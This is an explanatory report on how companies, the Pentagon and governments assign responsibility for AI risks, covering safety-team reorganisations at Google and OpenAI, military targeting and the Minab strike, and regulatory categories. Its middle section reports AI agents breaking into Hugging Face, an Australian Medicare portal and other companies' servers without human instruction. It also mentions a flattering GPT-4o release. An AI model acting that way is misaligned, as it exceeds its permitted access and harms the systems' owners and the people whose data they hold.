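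The team covers both ethics and safety. It tests whether models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Combining the two subjects did not settle where the team should sit, so merging ethics and safety into a single function, as some propose, leaves the dispute about access and independence open.

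Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that staff feared the move would compromise the independence of their research. They also feared it would cut them off from the work of Gemini's developers, which could make it harder to ask the right research questions. DIGITIMES adds a concern that the team would be less able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models. Some members asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

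Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their influence on its models and products. This differs from the closeness Pichai wanted in 2024. Responsibility staff may learn more from one another in a single division, but this doesn't help them find out what the Gemini engineers plan to build next.

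### How much access each kind of test needs

Losing access would probably harm the psychological studies more than the weapons tests. Suppose the Gemini team plans a feature that lets the chatbot start conversations with users, and researchers want to follow volunteers for eight weeks to see whether lonely people come to depend on it. If they hear about the feature 12 weeks before launch, they will finish with four weeks to spare, but if they hear only three weeks before, they will finish five weeks after the public has started using it.

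A weapons test can start later, because much of it involves asking a nearly finished model a prepared set of questions. Testers also need a version without the refusals from the builders, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may appear to lack knowledge it has. A written rule could require the Gemini team to supply that version by a fixed date, whichever division the testers work for. A rule that makes engineers mention every idea that might affect a lonely user is harder to write, and people often learn of such ideas by working in the same group.

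Placement in global affairs also affects the independence of the two kinds of work differently. The division doesn't have to launch Gemini, so its managers have less reason than the laboratory's to hurry a test. Its interest in how governments see Google should favour careful weapons testing, because a chatbot that helped a terrorist would damage the company's standing with them. Evidence that chatbots make some users more isolated could support new regulation or lawsuits, so the managers might prefer that nobody publish it. Google's earlier review of "sensitive topics" was also meant to prevent legal and regulatory trouble.

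Nobody has yet shown that the problems this reasoning predicts have occurred. The staff described their fears before the move, and the public knows of them mainly through one newspaper's report. Google could answer some of the concerns by publishing, for each major model, how many weeks before launch the responsibility team first had access and how many changes its findings led to. If the team's time with the model shrank after September 2026 while the number of changes stayed the same, the move would have done less harm than the staff expected.

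Google could also keep the team outside DeepMind and place some of its members with the Gemini engineers, as Microsoft did when its central security team lent advisers to product teams. For this to work, global affairs would have to protect advisers who annoyed the engineers, and the engineers would have to show advisers unfinished work. When Google refused the transfer requests, it lost an easy way to keep people close to models they already knew, though it may have wanted to keep the team together.

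### Team changes at OpenAI

OpenAI has changed its safety teams even more often. In 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, then disbanded it a year later, NBC DFW reported. Its AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the world was for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at about human level, according to Quartz. A third team, Mission Alignment, promoted OpenAI's stated aim of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

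The July 2026 changes also affected people who test models for release. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, announced his departure as the company merged safety with research.

| Date | Change | Where the people or duties went |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI disbands Superalignment | Research teams |
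| October 2024 | OpenAI disbands AGI Readiness | Economists to the new chief economist, others to various teams |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI disbands Mission Alignment | Seven staff to other teams; their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" |
| July 2026 | OpenAI merges safety with research | Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety |
| July 2026 | The ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, leaves | No replacement |
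| End of July 2026 | Disputed closure of the Preparedness team | Leads for separate risks, who report to Saachi Jain |

The table shows a lot of disruption, but it doesn't show that six risks lost their owners. Mission Alignment had only seven people and a brief so broad that it's hard to name a particular harm they could have measured or a product they could have stopped. If a company closes such a team, it may lose some useful criticism without leaving any specific risk unowned. Superalignment had a clearer research problem, which researchers elsewhere in the company could continue to work on and might have better access to the latest models while doing so.

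AGI Readiness is a harder case because its members can easily be reassigned, but a product group has little reason to keep asking whether its whole company is prepared. Miles Brundage, who led the team, said as he left that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. Similarly, when Microsoft, Meta and Twitter closed teams, work that helped a launch was easier to move elsewhere than work that mainly informed outsiders. Brundage wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, which Gebru and Mitchell had also lacked at Google, though he and OpenAI parted without a public quarrel.

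Senior people were also leaving. Besides Heidecke and Bakalar, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. When a company assigns a risk to one person, it has to name a successor quickly. Jain immediately became interim head of safety systems, but Bakalar had no successor, and OpenAI said that ethics did not have a single owner.

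Someone who knew the role told the Financial Times that Bakalar had concentrated on ethical ways of developing models, how people interact with AI and the debate over machine consciousness. The research teams can probably take on some of this work. OpenAI had already promised to include emotional reliance on chatbots in its standard safety tests, so at least one question about how people interact with AI is part of the release process. Machine consciousness has no such test and affects no launch date, so it is the subject most likely to be dropped if it is in nobody's job description.

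### Two accounts of the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and assigned its subjects, including biological risk and cybersecurity, to senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) says the company presented the change as streamlining ahead of its planned public share sale.

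OpenAI rejected the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web. The spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the company now called its head of safety. The Next Web admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added OpenAI's reply on 18 August.

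In both accounts, senior people are responsible for separate risks, and neither says that OpenAI stopped testing for them. The accounts disagree over whether those people still form a team. This could be a dispute about a label, or the specialists could no longer have a shared budget, regular meetings and a manager whose main job is catastrophic risk. OpenAI's statement names the person they report to but doesn't describe how they work together.

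A model can be dangerous through a combination of abilities that look acceptable separately. Suppose OpenAI scores a model from 0 to 10 for finding software flaws and for working unsupervised, and holds it back if either score reaches 7. A new model gets 6 for each, so the cybersecurity lead and the self-improvement lead can both correctly report a pass. Yet a model that is fairly good at finding flaws and can work for days unsupervised may be more dangerous than one that scores 7 for finding flaws but stops after every step. Somebody has to look at the two scores together and be able to order another test.

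By OpenAI's account, that person is Jain. She is well placed to notice the combination if she has time to study it and staff who aren't tied to a single subject. But Heidecke's work already included the company's preparedness evaluations, so reporting to a head of safety is not new. The July merger made a clearer change by putting safety under Glaese, who also leads research. Another is that there are now three leads below the head of safety, who may or may not still work as one team.

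Glaese can settle disputes between safety staff and researchers without going to the chief executive, as advocates of a single function want. An engineer who hides a bad result from the safety team would also be hiding it from their own vice president. But the same vice president needs research to move quickly. The Columbia accident investigators thought NASA should give the power to approve launches to people with no responsibility for cost or schedule. OpenAI did the opposite, at least at this level of management, though other executives or the board may still be able to overrule Glaese.

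The three leads also match the three severe risks that OpenAI tracks in its Preparedness Framework. Risks outside the framework, such as persuasion, which OpenAI removed in 2025, therefore have no lead in the arrangement the spokesperson described. A united Preparedness team working from the same list would have the same gap.

### The slowdown of Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its next model, Astra, to strengthen its internal security controls, according to the Financial Times. This counts against the fear that the reorganisation left nobody in charge, because only weeks after safety and research merged, somebody at OpenAI had the power to delay an important product over a risk and used it. People who favour seating safety staff with model builders can argue that the arrangement works as intended when the leaders who hear the warnings can also change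 the schedule.

The announcement doesn't show that safety staff caused the slowdown. OpenAI had recently admitted that its systems had hacked into another company during testing. The US government was restricting the release of powerful models, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. A company with no safety team might also have slowed down in that position.

Suppose a delay costs $50 million and another break-in would cost the company $400 million. If executives think the chance of a break-in is 2%, the delay saves an expected $8 million, so they don't delay. If an embarrassing incident raises their estimate to 20%, the expected saving is $80 million and they do. They change their decision because they now think the risk is larger, not because the safety staff have gained any authority.

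The better test of ownership would be whether OpenAI delays a model because its own staff found a problem, before any outsider is harmed. The company did poorly in the one well-documented case, when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. The Astra decision also concerned security, so we can infer little from it about who would delay a model because of its effect on lonely users or elections, where the damage to the company is less obvious.

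The slowdown was temporary, and by November OpenAI was releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, an updated version of the model. Such a delay is useful only if the company finishes the security work, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI did so without knowing which controls it added.

### Who must tell the people an AI agent has harmed

An AI agent that breaks into someone else's system creates a duty that doesn't fit easily into any of these teams. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's engineers took about two months to understand the unauthorised traffic they had seen. The company later called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and the Australian government did not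 hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Blueprint for Free Speech reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other companies' servers in July without a human telling them to.

Data protection law usually requires the organisation that held the data to report a breach. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, that organisation must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible. Australia's privacy law also relies on the data holder to report serious breaches. These rules make sense when the intruder is a criminal who won't report the break-in. They work less well when the intruder is a company's agent, because the company may have a full record of what happened while the victim doesn't know there was a break-in.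 The victim's deadline can't start until it is told of the breach or discovers it.

Rules for AI developers fill only part of this gap. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, normally within 15 days. But it defines those incidents mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a quiet intrusion into a database might not count. Even if it did, the report would reach the database's owner only if an official passed it on.

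The people at the developer who could send the warning have different reasons to wait. The engineers who run the agents have the logs and will usually know first, but an admission could delay their model. Lawyers may want to establish liability before anyone writes to the victim. A policy team knows whom to call in a foreign government, but it must protect the company's relations with that government. Each can reasonably think that somebody else should send the warning, as the teams with the shared chatbot did in the volunteer's dilemma.

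The delay also depends on when a company starts counting. Suppose an agent enters a health database on 1 June. An engineer notices strange traffic on 10 July, and lawyers confirm on 1 September that the agent reached patients' records. A company policy of notifying the victim within three days could work in two ways:

| The three days start when | Deadline | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
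| Lawyers confirm what happened | 4 September | 95 |
| An engineer first notices unexplained traffic to an outside system | 13 July | 42 |

The earlier deadline gives the database's owner 53 more days to close the hole and check for other damage. It will also produce false alarms, because some strange traffic turns out to be harmless, and people may stop reading a company's warnings if it sends too many. A short first message would make false alarms less of a burden. It could give the time of the traffic and the address of the system, and leave the explanation for later.

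Even the stricter rule would not shorten the 39 days before anyone at the developer noticed anything. Only better monitoring can do that, and the people who run the agents are best placed to provide it. The decision to notify the victim, however, could go to someone who receives the logs automatically and can make contact without permission from the research, legal or policy teams. That person would need the same access as someone who sits with the model builders, and a boss who isn't responsible for the model's launch.

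A court may eventually help decide who is responsible for such harm. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A ruling on safeguards might not settle how quickly a developer must warn the next victim.

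## Who answers for AI errors in military operations

Armed forces use AI to help choose targets, and an error can kill people who had nothing to do with the system. The US Department of Defense looked better prepared than most companies to say who is responsible for such errors, because in February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles for AI that cover both ethics and engineering.

The Department of Defense's *A Closer Look* lists the department's ethical principles for AI as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A company's ethics team would recognise "equitable", which commits the department to reducing unintended bias. "Reliable" reads more like a test engineer's specification. Each AI system must have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. "Governable"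 is also an engineering requirement. As reproduced in AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), it requires engineers to build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

An official who found an untested targeting tool could therefore call it a breach of ethics as well as a technical lapse. But the principles do not require any particular office to look for such breaches. That work fell to at least five groups.

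### Five groups with different tasks

The US Defense Department set up its first central AI office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, in 2018 under its chief information officer. In December 2021 the department replaced it with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose head reported directly to the deputy secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The CDAO's responsible AI staff published a voluntary toolkit in 2023 to help project teams apply the department's AI ethics principles, but the office's main job was to spread AI through the armed forces. It therefore had to encourage people to use AI while reminding them of its limits, and it could count new users much more easily than avoided errors.

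The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation was responsible for independent testing. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle and an anti-aircraft gun, and its director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress.

Other staff worked on civilian harm. An action plan of August 2022 gave the department 133 tasks for preventing, recording and responding to it. ProPublica reported that about 200 people worked on this, roughly 30 of them at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The rest included teams inside the regional commands, which run US operations in each part of the world. They mapped where civilians were before an attack and looked into reports of deaths afterwards. None of this was AI work as such, but an AI targeting tool can cause civilian harm by misidentifying a target.

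| Group | Task at the start of 2025 | Main part of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| CDAO | Turning the principles into guidance, and spreading AI | Looking |
| Test office | Overseeing realistic tests of the weapons on its list | Measuring |
| Civilian-harm staff | Mapping civilians, questioning targets, assessing deaths | Looking and measuring |
| Senior reviewers | Approving autonomous weapons | Stopping, before use |
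| Commanders | Deciding whether to strike | Stopping and answering |

Together the five groups held every part of ownership, but a warning from one still had to reach another that could act on it.

### The review of autonomous weapons

The senior reviewers' power comes from Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Such a weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

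Most of these weapons need approval twice. Before formal development, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the department's heads of policy and of research and engineering must approve the project. Before the weapon goes into service, the head of acquisition replaces the head of research and engineering as an approver. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon has passed realistic tests, that people can control it, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Some defensive systems under human supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

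This is more authority than most company ethics teams have, since senior people must give approval before anything happens. But it covers only weapons. Software that recommends 1,000 targets for officers to approve isn't an autonomous weapon under the directive, because a person still decides on each attack. The directive doesn't require anyone to approve such software before it is used, even if officers have only a minute to consider each recommendation.

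### Cuts to the test office

On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The office previously had 94 people, according to Military Times (2025). Hegseth wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid delivery of the best systems to troops. He also projected savings of more than $300 million a year.

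The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that civilian posts at the Pentagon's weapons testing office fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. A critical letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), also cites GAO but starts from 126 posts, so the size of the cut depends on which posts one counts.

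The number of weapons programmes that the office oversees also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found several reasons for this, so the staff cuts may explain only part of it. The workload still rose from about three programmes per civilian post (265 programmes and 89 posts) to nearly four (173 programmes and 45 posts), and the memo had also ended the support of outside analysts.

GAO credited the reorganisation with streamlining some processes but found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to the lawmakers' letter, which quotes the audit, staff lost access to a central store of test data for about two months. The letter also says that only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster purchasing route were on the office's list, and that GAO had heard concerns that the armed services might be using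 such routes to avoid testing. A department in a hurry to field AI has good reason to use them.

The audit shows a loss of measuring capacity, but it covers weapons in general, and GAO did not tie any failed AI system to the cuts. Outsiders also lost access to some information. According to the letter, the department had taken all of the office's unclassified annual reports off its website by 31 July 2026.

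### Cuts to civilian-harm work

The civilian-harm offices lost most of their people without any announced decision to close them. In February 2025 the acting head of policy and the secretary of the army each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that Hegseth had not announced a decision as of April 2026. By then the army had stopped paying for a database of civilian-harm incidents that was due to start operating in October 2025. The committee in charge of the plan had last met in December 2024. An official at one regional command said it had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. Another official did not want to spend money on a programme that might change.

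The Intercept (2026) reported that the centre went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, though other reports put the starting figure nearer 30. The army folded the centre into its policy offices. *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) reports that one army official called this streamlining and another called it "strategic sidelining". Defence officials told Stars and Stripes (2025) that the cuts were part of a wider effort to let commanders concentrate on "lethality".

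Responsibility was already unclear before the cuts. The Inspector General found that the committee did not name the offices chiefly responsible for each task until December 2024, more than two years after the plan began. Even then, it assigned some tasks to "combatant commands", meaning all the regional and specialist commands at once. This created a volunteer's dilemma, in which each command could leave the work to the others. None of the plan's 11 objectives was complete by the September 2025 deadline.

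The department's policy chief said the department did not need a plan to comply with the law because it already complied. He said it had named a senior civilian official for civilian casualties, as one law requires, and that the centre required by another law was still running with full-time staff. He added that the centre and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. The Inspector General replied that the official must also develop the policy and oversee compliance with it, and that the centre has specific duties.

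Both this centre and the test office exist because Congress wrote them into law, and both survived with far fewer people. A statute can stop a secretary from abolishing an office, but these two statutes did little to ensure that the offices could do their work. In its defence law for 2026, Congress went further and told the department to request enough money for the test office to fulfil its duties.

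### The CDAO and the 2026 strategy

On 14 August 2025 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, moved the CDAO under the head of research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service called this in effect a demotion. Feinberg wrote in his memo that the move would unify AI strategy, development and use, and bring researchers closer to the people who deploy their systems. A defence official told MeriTalk that it would create "a powerful innovation engine" without adding layers of review. Pichai had given a similar reason for moving Google's responsibility staff closer to its models.

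The best-known objections were about speed. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Joint AI Center, said the move signalled to the armed forces that AI was not a priority. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025), Radha Plumb, who had run the CDAO, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, warned that AI projects would get stuck in slow budget and administrative processes. They also argued that responsible use and rapid adoption do not conflict, and that human oversight and accountability rules already guarded against catastrophic risks. They did not argue that the move would remove those rules.

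The loss of people may matter more than the reporting line. DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* lists senior staff who left in early 2025, including the former acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance. The CDAO later abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, which had a budget of more than $340 million in 2024. An official told DefenseScoop that the impact would be minimal because each of the other directorates had its own technical staff. This is the argument for embedding specialists in each directorate, but the official would not say where the abolished directorate's people and duties had gone.

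Besides changing the organisation, Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 told the department to become "AI-first" and to field new commercial models quickly. It set up a way to waive non-statutory requirements that slow projects down, and argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI. It also told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. Under the heading of responsible AI, Hegseth wrote mainly about using models without ideological tuning or supplier limits on lawful military use.

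This changes the meaning of the phrase, which in 2020 covered testing and the power to switch a system off. The five principles remain on the CDAO's website, but the Department of Defense's news story about them, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, now has a banner marking it as part of a historical collection. The CDAO still promises systems that are "secure and responsible" and says people are the ultimate decision-makers. It lists no responsible AI unit in its description of its organisation, though one could exist. Its projects for 2026 include a network of AI agents, and the first agents for targeting are due within a year.

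### Britain's responsible officers

The British approach starts with named people. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936* (2024), a directive on dependable AI, tells teams to take ethical questions to a Responsible AI Senior Officer. According to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), 17 defence organisations have appointed one, from the Royal Navy to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. Each officer submits an annual statement, backed by auditable evidence, on whether their organisation follows the ministry's AI policy.

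The responsible officers make sure that somebody develops, tests and certifies systems and takes responsibility for deploying them in operations, but they do none of this themselves. They also make sure that staff can take a problem to a more senior person. Teams manage most risks at the lowest appropriate level, while novel, contentious or high-risk uses may need approval from ministers. The officers organise the search for risks and are accountable for that process, but other people are responsible for measuring the risks and stopping systems, so the arrangement depends on how well they all communicate.

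The evidence on how this works comes mostly from the ministry. In September 2024 the officers were still working out how to fit the new duties into their reporting structures and where to find the resources, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024). A year later the ministry said its progress was at a formative stage. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The officers reported a shortage of qualified people in every statement, and the ministry called this the most significant challenge. Some officers relied on experts who helped alongside their main jobs.

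The ministry's summary gives no number of systems that the named officers reviewed, changed or stopped, so it can't show whether they affect what the armed forces use. It does show that the ministry knows whom to ask. The Pentagon's committee on civilian harm did not know this for many of its tasks until late 2024.

Outside scrutiny has been intermittent. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), the panel met on 3 December 2025 for the first time since February, and the ministry had not yet confirmed its future chair. Members asked to meet more often. They were advising on a revision of the responsible AI policy, and some wanted it to give more attention to the ethical risks of *not* using AI.

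The same meeting discussed software that helps officers choose targets. Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the panel that false information from this software does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it, so safeguards should focus on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore it. Panel members added that AI used earlier in the process can shape a later decision without anyone noticing. They wanted armed forces to be able to trace which systems had informed a decision and how people had checked them.

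### The school in Minab

Twelve weeks later, on 28 February 2026, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, next to an Iranian military compound in Minab, southern Iran. It was the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other reports give totals of up to about 180.

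*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. They had help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps officers plan and command strikes. Former officials told O'Connor that such systems had largely worked as programmed, and that people may be unable to keep up with them.

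Most of what is publicly known about the cause of the Minab school strike comes from unnamed officials. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. According to a person familiar with the finding, cited in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had relied on target coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The site had changed, but nobody had adequately updated the intelligence record (Chennamkulath, 2026, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*).

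Later reports suggest that the information needed to prevent the strike was available. The US military missed a note saying that the site was a school, according to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's software for developing targets contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

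The role of AI is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that a common kind of human mistake was more likely. Bloomberg has since reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review listed reliance on Palantir's system as a contributing factor, along with old intelligence and the loss of civilian-harm staff. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. These accounts are compatible if Maven accurately passed on a bad record and officers trusted it too much. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his opinion and not a finding.

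Others have denied responsibility or said little. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain, and then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings. Israel says it had no role, and two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had discussed this target with Israeli forces beforehand. When Bloomberg asked the Defense Intelligence Agency about its databases, the agency said its analysts' work was thorough but didn't address the flaws.

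The full investigation into the Iran school strike remains unpublished. Lawmakers told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that a general from outside Central Command led it and submitted a first version in April, which Central Command then held on to. On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon had still not released them in late November.

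### Who owns an old target record

If these reports are right, an outdated target record fits none of the usual categories. It isn't a fault in the model, since a perfect program would have ranked the same false record just as highly. Testing the software before release would not have found it either, because the error was in a record about one building in Iran and the testers would have been examining the program.

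The 2020 principles cover this kind of error only in general terms. The "responsible" principle requires staff to use appropriate judgement and care with AI, which an officer who skipped a warning to save time arguably failed to do. The "traceable" principle requires them to understand an AI system's data sources. But neither principle makes anyone responsible for checking that a database's description of a building is still correct.

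The reports suggest who held each part of ownership except answering for the error. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the target databases, so keeping records up to date was its job. Alerts in the targeting software gave at least a rough measure of the data's age. Officers at Central Command could have delayed the strike until somebody looked again. Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the record or for the decision to ignore the alerts. The agency can say that the software warned users, and Central Command can say that it relied on the agency's data. Leveson would call this a boundary area, where two controllers each look after their own side.

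Current and former civilian-harm staff told ProPublica that it is impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented the deaths. The database that the army stopped funding stored reports of harm, so it wouldn't have corrected a list of targets. A team that questioned targets before the war might have noticed the school if it had been given enough time.

That time need not have been long. The figures below are invented, and they assume that an analyst needs two hours to check a record against recent images:

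| Records checked before the strikes | Number of records | Analyst hours | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All targets | 1,000 | 2,000 | 250 |
| Targets with records more than five years old | 150 | 300 | 38 |
| Old records with a school or hospital nearby on a public map | 20 | 40 | 5 |

Checking everything would take 250 people a full shift, which a commander might reasonably refuse on the first day of a war. Five people could do the narrowest check. Some targeting experts have suggested a similar check, in which software compares targets with services such as Google Maps and passes anomalies to a person. This would miss a school that isn't on the map, and someone would still need the authority to hold back a target until the check was complete.

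The test office could also examine this weakness without knowing about any particular building. Testers could plant a few outdated records in an exercise run at the speed of a real campaign and count how many strikes the officers approved based on them. This would test the officers and the software together, which is closer to what the "reliable" principle requires than testing the software alone.

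Putting ethics and safety staff in one office would have changed little at Minab, because the reported gap was between the agency that kept the data and the command that used it. If officers did see the alerts and ignore them, the case also supports the view that authority matters more than organisational structure, since somebody needed the power to require a check that would slow the campaign.

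### Whether a supplier may limit military use

According to The New York Times, Anthropic's model Claude worked alongside Maven, identifying points of interest for intelligence officers but not creating targets itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

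By then Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over who decides what Claude may do. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

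The government's argument is partly about reliability, because a commander who depends on a model needs to know that its maker won't alter or withdraw it during a campaign. Most of the appeals judges accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). There is also a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president and Congress can pass a law, but neither voters nor soldiers choose the head of an AI company.

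Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance need different defences. The first can be a statement about reliability, like an aircraft maker's maximum load. The developer has tested the model and may know that it isn't dependable enough to choose targets alone. Under the department's own principle of "reliable" AI, systems should have explicit, well-defined uses, and a supplier's warning about untested uses would help it meet that standard. The second limit is a judgement about rights, and the model might do the work very well. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, but it has no such advantage in deciding how far a government may watch its citizens. Supporters of the second limit have to argue that a company may refuse to take part in something lawful that it thinks is wrong.

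A supplier would in any case own only part of the risk. Anthropic can test Claude for weaknesses and measure them. It can't measure errors in classified operations, as Amodei's uncertainty about Minab shows, and its only way to stop a use is to withhold the product. A rival may then supply the same service, because one supplier's limits apply only to its own model. In June 2026, government lawyers said in a court filing supporting an Elon Musk data centre that the military had used Grok in strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*).

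Congress could write limits for every supplier into law, as it did with the test office. The present rules on autonomous weapons are department policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite. The Pentagon could also let an inspector with security clearance tell suppliers whether officers had used their models only in ways the suppliers had tested, without revealing the targets. The inspector would need a record of which model informed which strike, and the Pentagon has published no such record for Minab.

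## How governments divide safety from rights

Civilian governments also have to decide who handles harms that affect both safety and rights. If a face-matching system misidentifies someone, armed officers may arrest an innocent person, putting them in physical danger and violating their rights. The United States listed the two kinds of harm separately in 2024 and merged the lists a year later. The United Kingdom made one institute responsible for severe risks and left discrimination to older regulators. The European Union has a single legal definition covering both, which several authorities enforce.

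### The American lists

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, drew up separate lists of "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AI was safety-impacting if agencies relied on its output for decisions that could seriously affect life, health, the environment or critical infrastructure. It was rights-impacting if they relied on its output for decisions about people that significantly affected their civil rights, privacy, opportunities or access to public services. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt a set of safeguards for both kinds of AI or stop using them.

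The lists deliberately overlapped. For example, both included medical diagnosis. Rights-impacting systems needed all the safeguards required for safety-impacting systems and several more, so a system that was both had to meet the longer set. The danger was that an agency would notice only a system's effect on safety and leave out the additional safeguards for rights.

Control of access to government buildings was only on the safety list. Suppose a camera at the door compares each visitor's face with the photo on their identity card and wrongly rejects darker-skinned visitors more often. OMB's general definition of "rights-impacting" could still cover the camera if it kept people from a public service. But an official who worked only from the lists would not have to measure the difference in error rates.

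In April 2025 OMB replaced this memo with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which has a single category, "high-impact" AI. The door camera and a police face search are now on the same list and need the same safeguards. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stresses how much OMB kept, including testing, impact assessments and waivers. The differences are mostly in the safeguards that had applied only to rights:

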